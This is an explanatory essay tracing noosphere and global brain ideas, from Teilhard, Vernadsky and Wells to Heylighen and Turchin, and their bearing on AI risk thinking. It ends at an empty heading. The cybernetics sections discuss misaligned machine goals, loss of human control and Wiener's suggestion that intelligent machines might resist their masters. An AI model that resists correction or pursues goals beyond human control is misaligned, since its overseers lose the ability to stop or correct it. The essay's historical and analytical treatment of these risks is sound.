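# How noosphere and global brain ideas shaped AI risk thinking, and where the two parted

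## The two ideas and the words they use

The noosphere is a layer of thought and culture that, in one view of Earth's history, spread across the planet as life had earlier. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin made the word famous, and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky developed his own version of the idea. The global brain, a newer and more technical idea, is the network of people, computers and stored knowledge, regarded as a nervous system for the planet. Most writers on either idea have expected it to benefit people.

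People who think about AI risk ask what happens to humanity if machines become far more intelligent than their makers, and they usually worry about the answer. Their thinking and the noosphere and global brain ideas both owe much to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. A few people have been involved in both.

### Two expectations

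The hopeful view starts from the fact that people already solve together problems that none of them could solve alone. Faster communication and better shared records let more people do so, on harder problems. On this view, if the process goes far enough, the connected whole becomes wiser than its members, and because its members are people, they share in the benefit. In a bold version of this view, *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the coming suprahuman intelligence will be spread across all the people and artifacts that the Internet connects, rather than contained in a single AI system. He thinks this system could show a practical version of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence within a few decades. He grants that many dangers lie on the way, but calls the scenario "fundamentally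 optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to gloom about such things as superintelligent robots. A bigger and faster network might well know more and do more, but its size and speed give no obvious reason to expect it to be benevolent.

The fearful expectation starts with a machine rather than a crowd. Engineers build a system more capable than they are. Its goals differ, perhaps only slightly, from what they meant, and by the time they notice, they can no longer correct it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015) summarizes the book as arguing that advanced AI is potentially a major existential risk and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps even restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. Goertzel is among those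 with ties to both camps. He is an AI developer who had helped start the main discussion group on the global brain two decades earlier.

Both sides accept that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible. When Heylighen's paper came out as a book chapter in 2014, its subtitle included the phrase "a Global Superintelligence". The two sides disagree about what such an intelligence would consist of and whether people would be part of it or obstacles to it, though both kinds could exist in the same world.

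### The vocabulary

Emergence occurs when a whole shows behaviour that none of its parts shows alone. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions without a central controller. Herbert Spencer described an example in his 1860 essay *The Social Organism*. Lancashire made cotton, Staffordshire pottery and Sheffield cutlery, and this division of labour had grown up as people pursued their own livelihoods, without a king or parliament arranging it. Neither term implies a good outcome, as the traffic jam shows.

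A superorganism is a group of organisms that acts in some ways like a single organism. An ant colony, for example, finds food and defends itself without any ant directing the others. Heylighen applies the term to global society, with individual people as the component organisms. The likeness need not extend to consciousness, since a colony can forage like a single animal without having any experience of its own.

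Superintelligence means an intellect, whether one machine or a collective, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in nearly everything, including science, planning and persuasion. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone qualifies, but a flood that ruins a city does not, because people rebuild.

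Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls and unsolved problems, and an AI system that learns from the wrong measure can go wrong in the same way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS, calls systems "misaligned" when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly. According to the report, misalignment makes it more likely that one or more systems will operate beyond anyone's control. Experts differ widely on how likely such a loss of control is, and some call it implausible. Developers, users and society may also want different things, so a system could satisfy its developer and still be misaligned with the others.

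The meanings of "noosphere" and "global brain" also vary between sources. Heylighen describes his research as being about the emerging "global brain" or noosphere, as though the words were interchangeable. But Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which he compiled, reserves "global brain" for an emerging intelligent network. In *What, Then, Is Noosphere Evolution?*, Steve McIntosh (2026) uses "noosphere" for the development of thought and the growth of human culture as a domain of evolution in its own right. That domain existed long before computers, so someone can believe that culture evolves and still doubt that the Internet will ever think.

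### Three families of global brain thought

Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* gives the usual classification of writers in the tradition, sorting them by their guiding metaphor. Organicists see society as a living thing, encyclopedists want a universal store of knowledge, and emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness.

Spencer is the leading organicist, and an awkward one. His 1860 essay lists four ways in which societies resemble organisms. They start small and grow, they become more complex, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives its members. He then lists four differences. Societies have no fixed outer shape, their members are scattered, and those members move about; Spencer talks each of these down with examples from algae, jellyfish and the settled habits of tradesmen. He takes the last difference more seriously. In an animal only a special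 tissue feels, while in a society every member does. An animal's parts may rightly serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable. But "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness", and so the State exists for its citizens and may not sacrifice them to some supposed benefit of its own. (He qualified the point in a way that reads badly now: the labouring classes, he thought, felt less than the cultivated.)

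Spencer, an early and influential writer on society as an organism, denied that it had a mind of its own. Heylighen attributes this to the period, since Spencer had no concept of a global information network and therefore found nothing in society that resembled a brain. That may explain why Spencer missed the brain, but it does not rebut his argument, which depends on feeling rather than on how the parts are connected. Anyone who claims that the connected whole is conscious rejects Spencer's reason for putting citizens first, and needs to give citizens another one.

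Heylighen himself criticizes organicism on political grounds, because it plays down conflict. Rulers have found that convenient since at least the time of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who told rebellious plebeians that the hands should not rise against the body's other organs.

The encyclopedists wanted something more practical. Around 1737 the Chevalier de Ramsay, a freemason, called for a universal dictionary that would grow with every century, and Diderot and d'Alembert published their *Encyclopédie* between 1751 and 1772. By the end of the nineteenth century no set of volumes could hold what people knew. The Belgian Paul Otlet, founder of what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents instead. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe, and everything people did, as it happened. A reader in an armchair could call up any passage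 on a personal screen. Brain Pickings (2014) describes the hardware Otlet had in mind, including "selection machines" that would find a single fact on microfilm, and reports that he called the whole system a *réseau mondial*, or worldwide network.

The novelist H. G. Wells wanted the same store of knowledge for a more urgent reason. In the lectures and essays collected in *World Brain* (Wells, 1938), which date from 1936 to 1938, when Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin were in power, he complained that the people who knew things had no influence on events. He proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he pictured more as a clearing house than as a row of books. A large staff of editors would receive, compare and summarise the work of every university and research institute, then send the results through schools and the press to some two billion educated people. Microfilm copies could be kept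 in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, so that no single catastrophe could destroy the collection. Wells hoped that the common outlook it produced would end by "dissolving human conflict into unity".

Wells argues for an encyclopaedia on the grounds that people quarrel largely because they are ignorant and have no shared picture of the world. But he also describes a private meeting in London of distinguished scientists who were distressed that others were using one invention after another to harm human life. This example weakens his argument, because the people doing the harm had the knowledge they needed. Heylighen similarly criticises the whole family of ideas for relying too much on rational planning and neglecting the potential for conflict.

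Wells is also torn between freedom and control. He rejects "an improvised knowledge dictatorship" and insists that scholars keep their independence, but in the same lecture he wants an intellectual authority strong enough to "control and direct our collective life". The copies would be scattered, but one organisation would edit them. The only alternative he could see to building this larger mind was social dissolution, followed by either the evolution of a more powerful type of human being or extinction. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks extinction may follow if people succeed in building it.

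Wikipedia, which Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2001 and volunteers write, is the nearest thing to Wells's encyclopaedia. Heylighen judges that it approaches the world memory Otlet and Wells wanted but remains far from an active, autonomous global brain. In *H. G. Wells’s World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker*, Alex Wright extends the comparison to present-day AI systems. He argues that they produce only the appearance of a unified world brain, and that a largely unseen workforce makes this appearance possible.

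Teilhard represents the emergentists. He held that consciousness rises with complexity and that humanity was therefore becoming "a single vast grain of thought". Heylighen suspects the emergentists of wishful thinking because they do not say how or why the new level should appear. He cites two of Teilhard's successors, the British writer Peter Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress. They noted that a brain has about ten billion neurons and that the world would soon have about ten billion people, and took the match as a sign that a planetary brain was close. The accepted number of neurons has since risen to about a hundred billion, so the figures no longer match.

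Heylighen's classification is useful, but he drew it up to lead to his own theory, evolutionary cybernetics, which is supposed to repair a defect in each family. The families also overlap more than their labels suggest. Otlet, filed under encyclopedism, wrote of a human being "assimilated into a being that has become omniscient", which resembles Teilhard's thinking, and Wells asked for a world intelligence "conscious of itself". It is safer to treat the families as three claims that one author can combine. Each claim needs its own support, because a library can be complete without being conscious, and a society whose parts depend on one another may still treat some of them badly.

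### From the 1920s to 2026

The argument continues inside the Church that kept Teilhard's main works out of print while he lived. In May 2026 the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) addressed safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Two weeks later Ilia Delio (2026), a Catholic sister and theologian, objected in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* that the encyclical's answer to what being human now means, which she sums up in the word "remain", was too small.

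The table combines the two lines of thought in one timeline. Its dates for the global brain come mostly from Heylighen's review and Goertzel's recollections for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1920s | Teilhard, Vernadsky and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy bring the word "noosphere" into use in Paris |
| 1938 | Wells publishes *World Brain* |
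| 1948 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1955 | Teilhard dies, and *The Phenomenon of Man* appears in French |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines |
| 1977 | The computer scientist Valentin Turchin publishes *The Phenomenon of Science*, its title a tribute to Teilhard |
| 1982 | Russell introduces the term "global brain" |
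| 1993 | The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicts a technological "singularity" |
| 1996 | Heylighen and Goertzel start the Global Brain Group, which holds its first workshop in Brussels in 2001 |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Heylighen's optimistic chapter appears in the same year |
| 2026 | Pope Leo XIV releases *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May, and Delio replies from Teilhard on 8 June |

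A sequence of dates shows who came first, but not who influenced whom. Turchin acknowledged the influence behind his title, while Wells's world brain may resemble a modern AI system without having influenced it. The first question is therefore what the older tradition passed on to the people who now worry about AI, as shown by citations, friendships or shared membership. The second is why thinkers who began from such similar pictures of mind and evolution came to expect such different outcomes. The third and hardest is which of their assumptions, if given up, would turn hope into alarm or alarm into hope.

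## The noosphere: Teilhard's argument and its critics

"Noosphere" joins the Greek words for mind and sphere, on the model of "atmosphere". Vernadsky lectured on geochemistry at the Sorbonne in 1922–23, explaining how living things drive the chemistry of the Earth's surface. According to course notes from the Collège de France, Teilhard and Le Roy attended and discussed the lectures, and Le Roy introduced the word in his own course at the Collège in 1926–27. Teilhard had already used it in an unpublished essay, though accounts of his first use range from 1922 to 1925. Vernadsky later said he got the word from Le Roy.

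For Vernadsky, the noosphere was the biosphere in a new state. Life had changed the chemistry of air, sea and rock, and human reason was now changing it again. He thought the new phase began when people mastered nuclear processes and could turn one element into another. Such claims can be checked. Clément Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, notes that people and machines now move more rock and sediment each year than rivers and erosion do. Vernadsky also believed that evolution had a direction, but his noosphere requires no mind beyond those of individual people. According to EBSCO's *Vernadsky Publishes The Biosphere*, his son George, a historian at Yale, and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson arranged for *American Scientist* to print a summary of his ideas in 1945, fourteen years before Teilhard's main book came out in English.

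In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin describes the noosphere as "an envelope of thinking substance" outside and above the biosphere. He expected this layer to converge on the Omega Point, his term for a final state in which human minds unite with one another and with God. A geologist could accept Vernadsky's version of the noosphere without accepting this one.

### The argument, premise by premise

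The fullest statement of the noosphere argument is Teilhard de Chardin's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955). He had a manuscript by 1938, but the Church banned its publication. The ban would lapse at his death, so he left the manuscript to a friend. His 1947 essay, which Vidal reprints in full with a commentary, is shorter and clearer. In plain language, the argument is as follows.

1. Complexity and consciousness rise together.
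2. A growing humanity lives on a closed globe, so people press ever closer together.
3. Communication turns this pressure into shared thought.
4. Humanity therefore becomes a whole more complex than any person, and a unified super-consciousness forms.

Teilhard called his opening premise the law of complexity-consciousness. He defined a thing as more complex when it has more parts and more links, of more kinds, between them. Molecules are more complex than atoms, cells than molecules, and animals than cells, and he held that inner life deepens at each step. Because he thought nothing could appear in evolution without some earlier trace, he attributed a faint psyche to every particle of matter. He thought reflection began with human beings, who not only know, as animals do, but also know that they know.

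This pressing together begins what he called planetisation. Other successful groups of animals spread out and split into thousands of species, but humans spread over the whole Earth and stayed one species because migration and intermarriage kept mixing them. Then they ran out of empty land. Because the Earth is a sphere, people with different ideas keep running into one another, whereas on an endless plain they would have moved apart and thought would have thinned out.

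Teilhard argued that contact between people becomes shared thought because they inherit more than genes. People also inherit what earlier generations learned, through schools, libraries, laws and tools, and a child cut off from these would be helpless. His example is the idea of the atom, which no single person could have worked out or could exhaust, but which everyone can share. He thought the process must have a limit ("Every cone has an apex"), which humanity would reach, perhaps after several million years, when it reflected on itself as a whole, as each person already does. He insisted that this union would preserve the persons in it.

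Teilhard's claims about crowding and communication are empirical, and they have held up well. Population kept growing, and so did organised research. Vidal cites a UNESCO count of 8.8 million full-time researchers in 2018, up almost 14 per cent in four years. That is still only 0.11 per cent of humanity, so Vidal doubts Teilhard's further claim that research is becoming the species' principal function. But more contact does not always bring agreement, since neighbours can get on worse for knowing a great deal about each other.

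The law of complexity-consciousness only looks empirical. Comparing animals' brains gives it some support in the middle of the scale, but nobody has measured the consciousness of a molecule or a city. Teilhard wrote that complexity and consciousness are "experimentally" inseparable, and even Vidal, who is sympathetic to him, objects that no experiments support such a general claim. Teilhard also admitted a difficulty at the top of the scale. Humanity, unlike a brain, is made of parts that themselves think, and no superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared. His conclusion depends on assuming that a society is the next item in the series after atoms, cells and animals. Spencer refused to make that assumption, even though he viewed society as an organism.

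Omega itself is a theological idea. Teilhard believed that it already existed and was drawing minds towards it, and he acknowledged that he would never have proposed the hypothesis if he had not found its model, and its "living reality", in his Christian faith. Yet he opened the book by asking people to read it "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", and his critics judged it as one.

### What he made of computers

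Teilhard wrote the 1947 essay when electronic computers were a novelty, and he welcomed them. He argued that other animals had turned their own limbs into tools, a paw becoming a pincer or a wing, and were trapped by the specialisation. People kept an unspecialised hand and made their tools separately. Those tools came to depend on one another, until all the machines on Earth "tend to form a single, vast, organized mechanism". He included radio and television in this mechanism because they linked minds. He also included the "astonishing electronic computers", which handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, spared people tedious work and raised the speed of thought. He expected them to revolutionise research. Vidal points out that Teilhard discussed networks and computers in one paragraph without connecting the two, so he came very close to describing the internet without doing so.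 He also missed how far computers would reach beyond research.

Teilhard found even mass unemployment reassuring. He argued that an economy run by machines would free millions of people for inquiry, just as automatic breathing and digestion free a person to think. Pushing them back into the machine would be "a biological absurdity". He did not explain how they would live in the meantime.

Teilhard asked whether people might end up crushed in a blind mechanism, and he granted that tools, once separate from the body, develop "a kind of autonomous vitality". But the danger he had in mind was regimentation, and he did not consider a machine with aims of its own. He treats every machine in the essay as an organ of human thought, which serves humanity as an organ serves its body. Much of his optimism depends on this assumption, but he never argues for it.

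### The two endings

Teilhard was certain that the world would not end early. He listed ways it might, including a comet, microbes, sterility and war, and called each perfectly feasible, but he claimed "higher reasons for being sure that they will not happen". He argued that life and thought had each arisen on Earth only once. If humanity failed, nothing could replace it, and the universe would have aborted its own work, which he considered absurd.

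This is a bad argument. If humanity is irreplaceable, losing it would be an immeasurable disaster, but that doesn't affect how likely the loss is. Someone worried about existential risk can agree with Teilhard that humanity is irreplaceable and conclude that we should watch for comets.

He was much less sure how the process would end, provided humanity got that far. Near the end of *The Phenomenon of Man* he describes two possibilities. In one, science conquers disease and hunger, hatred fades, and the final convergence comes in peace. He thought this fitted his theory best and that people should work towards it as an ideal. In the other, evil grows alongside good until both peak, and people use their new collective powers against one another. Some accept Omega and others refuse it, the noosphere splits in two, and only the part that accepts reaches fulfilment. Teilhard remarks that this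 version agrees better with traditional apocalyptic thinking, and he says the noosphere splits "by virtue of the process which draws it together". So he did not think connecting people was enough to reconcile them.

He also feared that people might stop wanting to go on. He thought they would keep working and researching only while they believed that the universe was going somewhere, and he conceded that science could not demonstrate that it was. In *Some Reflections on Progress*, Teilhard de Chardin complains of a spreading scepticism presented as realism, and of a fashion for mocking any faith in the future. In the 1947 essay, he writes that a humanity that expected all its labour to end in nothing would feel cheated and "can only rebel". His idea of Omega answers that fear, since it means that the best of the work will survive. If Teilhard was right that people need this belief to carry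 on, he had a motive for hope, but the need is not evidence that the belief is true.

### Huxley's welcome

Soon after the English translation appeared, Bernard Towers wrote in *Teilhard de Chardin* that he could think of no other book by a Catholic priest that English newspapers and journals had praised so highly. One *Sunday Times* contributor thought Teilhard's book might be the book of the century.

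Julian Huxley, a leading evolutionary biologist and the first director general of UNESCO, wrote the introduction. He and Teilhard had met in Paris in 1946 and found that they had been thinking along similar lines since their twenties. Huxley had thought since 1913 that human history continued biological evolution beyond a critical point, and he had written that evolution was becoming conscious of itself in modern scientific man, a phrase that delighted Teilhard. Huxley had no commitment to Teilhard's Christianity, but he liked the attempt to treat humanity, including its values, as one natural phenomenon with a past and a direction.

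Huxley praised Teilhard warmly but had several reservations. He could not tell whether "noosphere" meant people thinking together or the body of ideas they live in. He preferred to call complexity a precondition of mind rather than its cause. He could not follow Teilhard's account of Omega, which seemed to be sometimes a future form of society and sometimes a god, and he worried that Teilhard undervalued cultural variety. Huxley's own hope was that humanity could realise the Earth's possibilities, provided it increased its knowledge and its love.

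Huxley also gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense. In a 1957 essay with that title, he proposed it as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself by realising new possibilities of its own nature. He does not use the word in his introduction to Teilhard. Teilhard wrote of a passage to "some sort of trans-humanity", according to Religion Online's summary of one of his essays, but he meant a passage out of the material world. The two were friends and correspondents for nearly ten years, so influence in either direction is likely enough, though the similar wording does not prove it.

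### Medawar's attack

Peter Medawar reviewed Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* for the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961 and called the greater part of it nonsense. He had just won a Nobel Prize for his work in immunology. His review is very funny and often cruel, but it also contains real arguments.

Medawar's most serious complaint is that Teilhard "cheats with words". Energy, tension, force and dimension have exact meanings in physics, and Teilhard used them as metaphors while keeping the authority of those meanings. In the book, he describes consciousness variously as a form of energy, a dimension, something with mass, and something made of particles. He also says that complexity grows in geometrical progression, though there is no single measure of complexity that could grow that way. Medawar points out that Teilhard's claim that the first cells were already infinitely complex leaves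 little room for complexity to increase.

Medawar then attacks the claim that evolution has a main line leading to mind. Teilhard distinguished "tangential" energy, the kind physicists measure, from a "radial" or psychic energy that rises with complexity, and he defined evolution as the growth of the radial kind. As evidence of that growth, he pointed to the enlargement of brains. He left out plants because they have no brains, and he was evasive about insects. Medawar sums this up by saying that every line of evolution leads towards bigger brains, "except only in those in which it does not occur". This objection is the most damaging because, if someone first picks out the lineages that grew cleverer, the trend towards cleverness he then finds is only a result of which lineages he picked.

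He allows that evolution often brings an increase in order or integration. A human egg, for example, carries richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. At best, he suggests, Teilhard's "radial energy" is a confused name for information in the engineers' sense, and the mistake is to call that information consciousness. He also speculates that genetic systems may tend to offer variants more elaborate than the situation requires, an idea that resembles Teilhard's rising complexity but is more modest and purely material.

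In the rest of the review, Medawar blames the book's appeal on an educated public with a taste for profundity and no training in analysis, and on a style so obscure that readers took it for depth. He also blames Huxley, who he thinks had mostly pointed out parallels between Teilhard's ideas and Huxley's own. Huxley had said he could not follow Teilhard all the way in reconciling Christianity with evolution, to which Medawar replies, "But, bless my soul, this reconciliation is just what Teilhard's book is about!"

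Other critics were more measured. In a 1960 review excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi credited the book with many luminous passages. But he thought it was so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm, and that such a text could only point towards problems, not solve them. *Science Survey* reported an objection from A. Kenny, a priest, that Teilhard attacked Descartes's conclusions while keeping his assumptions about the mind. Descartes had divided the world into thinking substance and matter, and Teilhard seems to repeat that division at a smaller scale by giving every particle an inside and an outside.

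Teilhard's politics troubled even Vidal. Teilhard wrote of "social totalization" and a "totalitarian mechanism". The French words can simply mean taking things as a whole, but Vidal calls the language negligent because fascists, Nazis and Stalinists had all talked of society as a superorganism. Teilhard also called for a "nobly human form of eugenics" for society as well as individuals. In 2017 John P. Slattery accused him of supporting racist eugenics and of praising the possibilities of Nazi experiments. Other Teilhard scholars dispute the charge.

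### What a defender can save

Medawar's critique is almost entirely about biology and metaphysics. He says almost nothing about the crowded globe, the second inheritance through culture or the network of machines, except to deny that cultural and genetic evolution are one continuous process. Someone could accept everything he says about radial energy and still believe that a connected humanity thinks in ways that scattered people cannot.

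Vidal's commentary offers the best defence along these lines, although he did not write it as a reply to Medawar. He gives up any special life force and orthogenesis, the old theory that a built-in drive pushes evolution towards perfection. He also rejects Teilhard's closing challenge to doubters to come up with something better, because it shifts the burden of proof. He replaces the inner drive with two results from cybernetics. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds, roughly, that a system can keep itself stable only if it has enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. The good regulator theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant, holds that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it. Vidal argues that as living things make one another's surroundings more complicated, natural selection will favour those with better models, and so with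 more intelligence.

This mechanism is real and doesn't require atoms to have a psyche, but it proves less than Teilhard wanted. Bacteria have regulated themselves for billions of years with very small models, so selection pushes some lineages towards intelligence but not most, as Medawar said. Vidal also infers richer consciousness from better models without showing that better models produce it.

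The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, avoids that gap by replacing consciousness with computation. He measures complexity by what the physicist Charles Bennett called logical depth, which is the time a computer would need to produce an object from something close to the shortest program that could generate it. A random pattern of dots is shallow because the shortest program just lists the dots, while an object that takes a long computation to produce is deep. One computer counts as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it. Teilhard's law then becomes the claim that more complex systems and more powerful computers emerge together.

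Steinhart's version answers the charge of vagueness but loses Teilhard's reason for expecting a good outcome. Teilhard believed that consciousness was growing and that, at its height, it would bring people together in love. Steinhart's revised law concerns computing power instead. If it is true, we should expect a planet-sized computer, but we can't infer from the law whether that computer would be kind.

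### The later line of descent

Steinhart also traces Teilhard's influence on later thinkers. It is clearest in the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who in 1986 reworked the Omega Point as a prediction about the universe, and who in turn influenced the roboticist Hans Moravec and other transhumanists. Tipler argued that life would fill the universe, that the universe would eventually collapse, and that computing power would grow without limit during the collapse, making it possible to resurrect everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which appears to refute him.

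The evidence of Teilhard's influence on the inventor Ray Kurzweil is thinner. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards our conception of God without ever reaching it, and Teilhard might have agreed with the first half. Steinhart shows that Teilhard's stages of cosmic history closely match Kurzweil's six epochs, but he sorted Teilhard's material under Kurzweil's headings himself. He thinks many transhumanists work within Teilhard's scheme without knowing where it came from, and he notes that Bostrom's 2005 history of the movement mentions Teilhard only once, in passing. That brief mention is consistent with unacknowledged influence, but equally consistent with transhumanists having reached similar ideas on their own.

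Delio, the theologian who answered the Pope in 2026, rejected Steinhart's reading in 2012. In a passage that the P2P Foundation quotes, she says that Teilhard wanted to deepen the process of life, not to escape biological limits through technology. Teilhard's work gives some support to both readings. He hoped that thought might "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself", an aim that transhumanists share. But he also thought that settling other planets was too unlikely to dwell on, and expected humanity to leave the Earth through God.

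## Cybernetics: warnings about machines and hopes for higher levels

Vidal's defence of Teilhard relied on cybernetics, as did much of the early worry about machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the subject the art of steersmanship, which is roughly what its Greek root means. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces the field to the Second World War, when Wiener and several colleagues began studying how systems use information about their own results while designing a new kind of antiaircraft gun.

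### How a feedback loop works

A household thermostat shows the basic idea of cybernetics. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, which gives the device a goal. Its sensor, a thermometer, reads 17, so the thermostat applies a correction by switching the boiler on. When the reading reaches 20, the boiler goes off. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the loop starts again, and it works without any theory of why the room got cold. Engineers call this feedback because the result of each action comes back as information that guides the next one.

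A thermostat can still go wrong. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room gets warmer than the set temperature. The thermostat also controls only the temperature at its thermometer. If the owner hangs it above a radiator, it will hold that spot at 20 degrees while people across the room are cold.

Much the same description fits living things. The Soviet computer scientist Valentin Turchin imagined an animal that "loves" water at 16 degrees. Its nerves represent that temperature as a certain frequency of impulses, and it swims about until it finds water at that temperature. Once people could describe a boiler and an animal in the same terms, they could ask what goals a cleverer machine might pursue, and whether a whole society might be a control system.

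Ashby thought that regulators could be stacked in hierarchies to amplify regulation, giving the designer who sets up the top regulator more control than he could exercise by hand. Ashby suspected that intelligence could be amplified too, if it is largely the power to select the right option from many. On that view, a mediocre chess player could build a machine that chooses better moves than he does. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, machines also do the designing.

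### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputes the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM to play checkers (draughts). It scored each legal move by factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weighting of those factors best fitted the games that ended in a win. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer.

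The programmer had written the learning procedure but had not chosen the weights the program used to beat him. Wiener thought designers of such machines would lose track of many of the steps between the data and the decision.

Wiener then argued that machines can be hard to control because they do many things far faster than people, even where they are no cleverer. People may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but understanding takes time and may come after the machine has finished, just as a driver may react too late to avoid hitting a wall. An off switch isn't enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but he falls over because he can't sense his position through them. If people can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave the machine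 at the start. They had better be sure, he wrote, that it is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He gave a commercial example and a military one. A bottle factory run for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe everyone out. If the scoring in the games differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

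Wiener had mentioned W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" in 1960, and he tells it at greater length in *God and Golem, Inc*. A soldier back from India shows a couple a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes. The husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to say that the machinery has killed him and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, offers them £200. They wish their son back, something knocks at the door in the dark, and they use the third wish to send it away. Wiener argued that such magic fulfils the exact words of a wish and ignores what the person meant, and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. A person programming a machine therefore has to state conditions, such as the son's survival, that a friend asked for £200 would take for granted.

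Wiener also explained why this seldom ruins us in ordinary life. Usually the feedback "goes through us", so we can see how things are going halfway and turn back. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. Engineers of his day trusted failsafe design, which makes a device fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. He thought this necessary but not sufficient, because it works only against dangers somebody has already recognised.

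The disaster Wiener describes requires both a wrong goal and a process too fast for people to stop. If people can watch the process and stop it, they can limit the damage from a wrong goal. Slowing a machine down, or making it report intermediate results, is therefore a safeguard that doesn't require getting the goal perfect. Wiener proposed a similar kind of supervision for machine translation. He didn't think anyone could write complete rules for a good translation, so he wanted an expert human translator to act as critic and teach the machine by exercises, as a teacher instructs pupils. But this only works while the human can still tell a good result from a bad one.

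Wiener's argument applies even to machines that don't resist their owners. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, another of his examples, the broom keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns, but it isn't trying to drown him. Wiener also suspected that intelligent machines might resist. He compared them to the clever Greek slaves of duller Roman masters, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He gave no mechanism for this, though, and the comparison is much weaker than his argument about speed and purpose. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, later gave the worry about purpose a more general form.

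A post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk has taken place, quotes the 1960 article under the title *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. The poster was surprised by how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's themes, which suggests that at least some people there had reached Wiener's conclusions without reading him.

### Turchin's ladder

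Turchin drew hopeful conclusions from the same science. He trained as a physicist, moved into computing in the 1960s and created the programming language Refal. *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977) describes the history of life, from the first cells to modern research, as a series of new levels of control. Turchin honours Teilhard in the title and quotes him in the book. But Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword, points out that Turchin rejected Teilhard's theology and relied on Darwinian trial and error.

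The central concept is the metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, defines it as the creation of a new system S′ that unites some number of copies of any system S, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. One copy is enough, so adding a timer that resets a thermostat at bedtime counts, since the timer adds a level that controls what the thermostat does.

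Turchin also had a shorthand for cases where nobody knows the mechanism in detail. If A is the old system's highest activity, he called the new activity "control of A." The lower steps of his ladder come from "On the Path Toward the Human Being," the third chapter of his book, and most of the examples below are his.

| New activity | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The position of a cell's parts | Cilia and flagella set the cell in motion |
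| Irritability, or simple reflex | Movement | A cell moves in response to a change around it |
| Complex reflex | Irritability | A nerve net's response depends on the animal's goal as well as the stimulus |
| Associating | Reflexes | A dog learns to connect a whistle with food |
| Thinking | Associating | A person invents a name for the lion and remembers it |
| Culture | Thinking | Language, social norms and science shape what people think |

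He thought the parts multiply mainly after a controller has started to form, because extra parts are not useful until then. They also specialise. A muscle cell in an animal, for example, has lost most of the abilities of a free-living cell.

The lower steps are fairly convincing, since a biologist can point to the nerves that do the controlling. The last step is harder to accept because it is not obvious what in a culture would correspond to a thermostat's goal, sensor and way of making corrections. Culture shapes thinking, but people also make culture by thinking, and Turchin's formula includes only the first influence.

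### The dissident and the super-being

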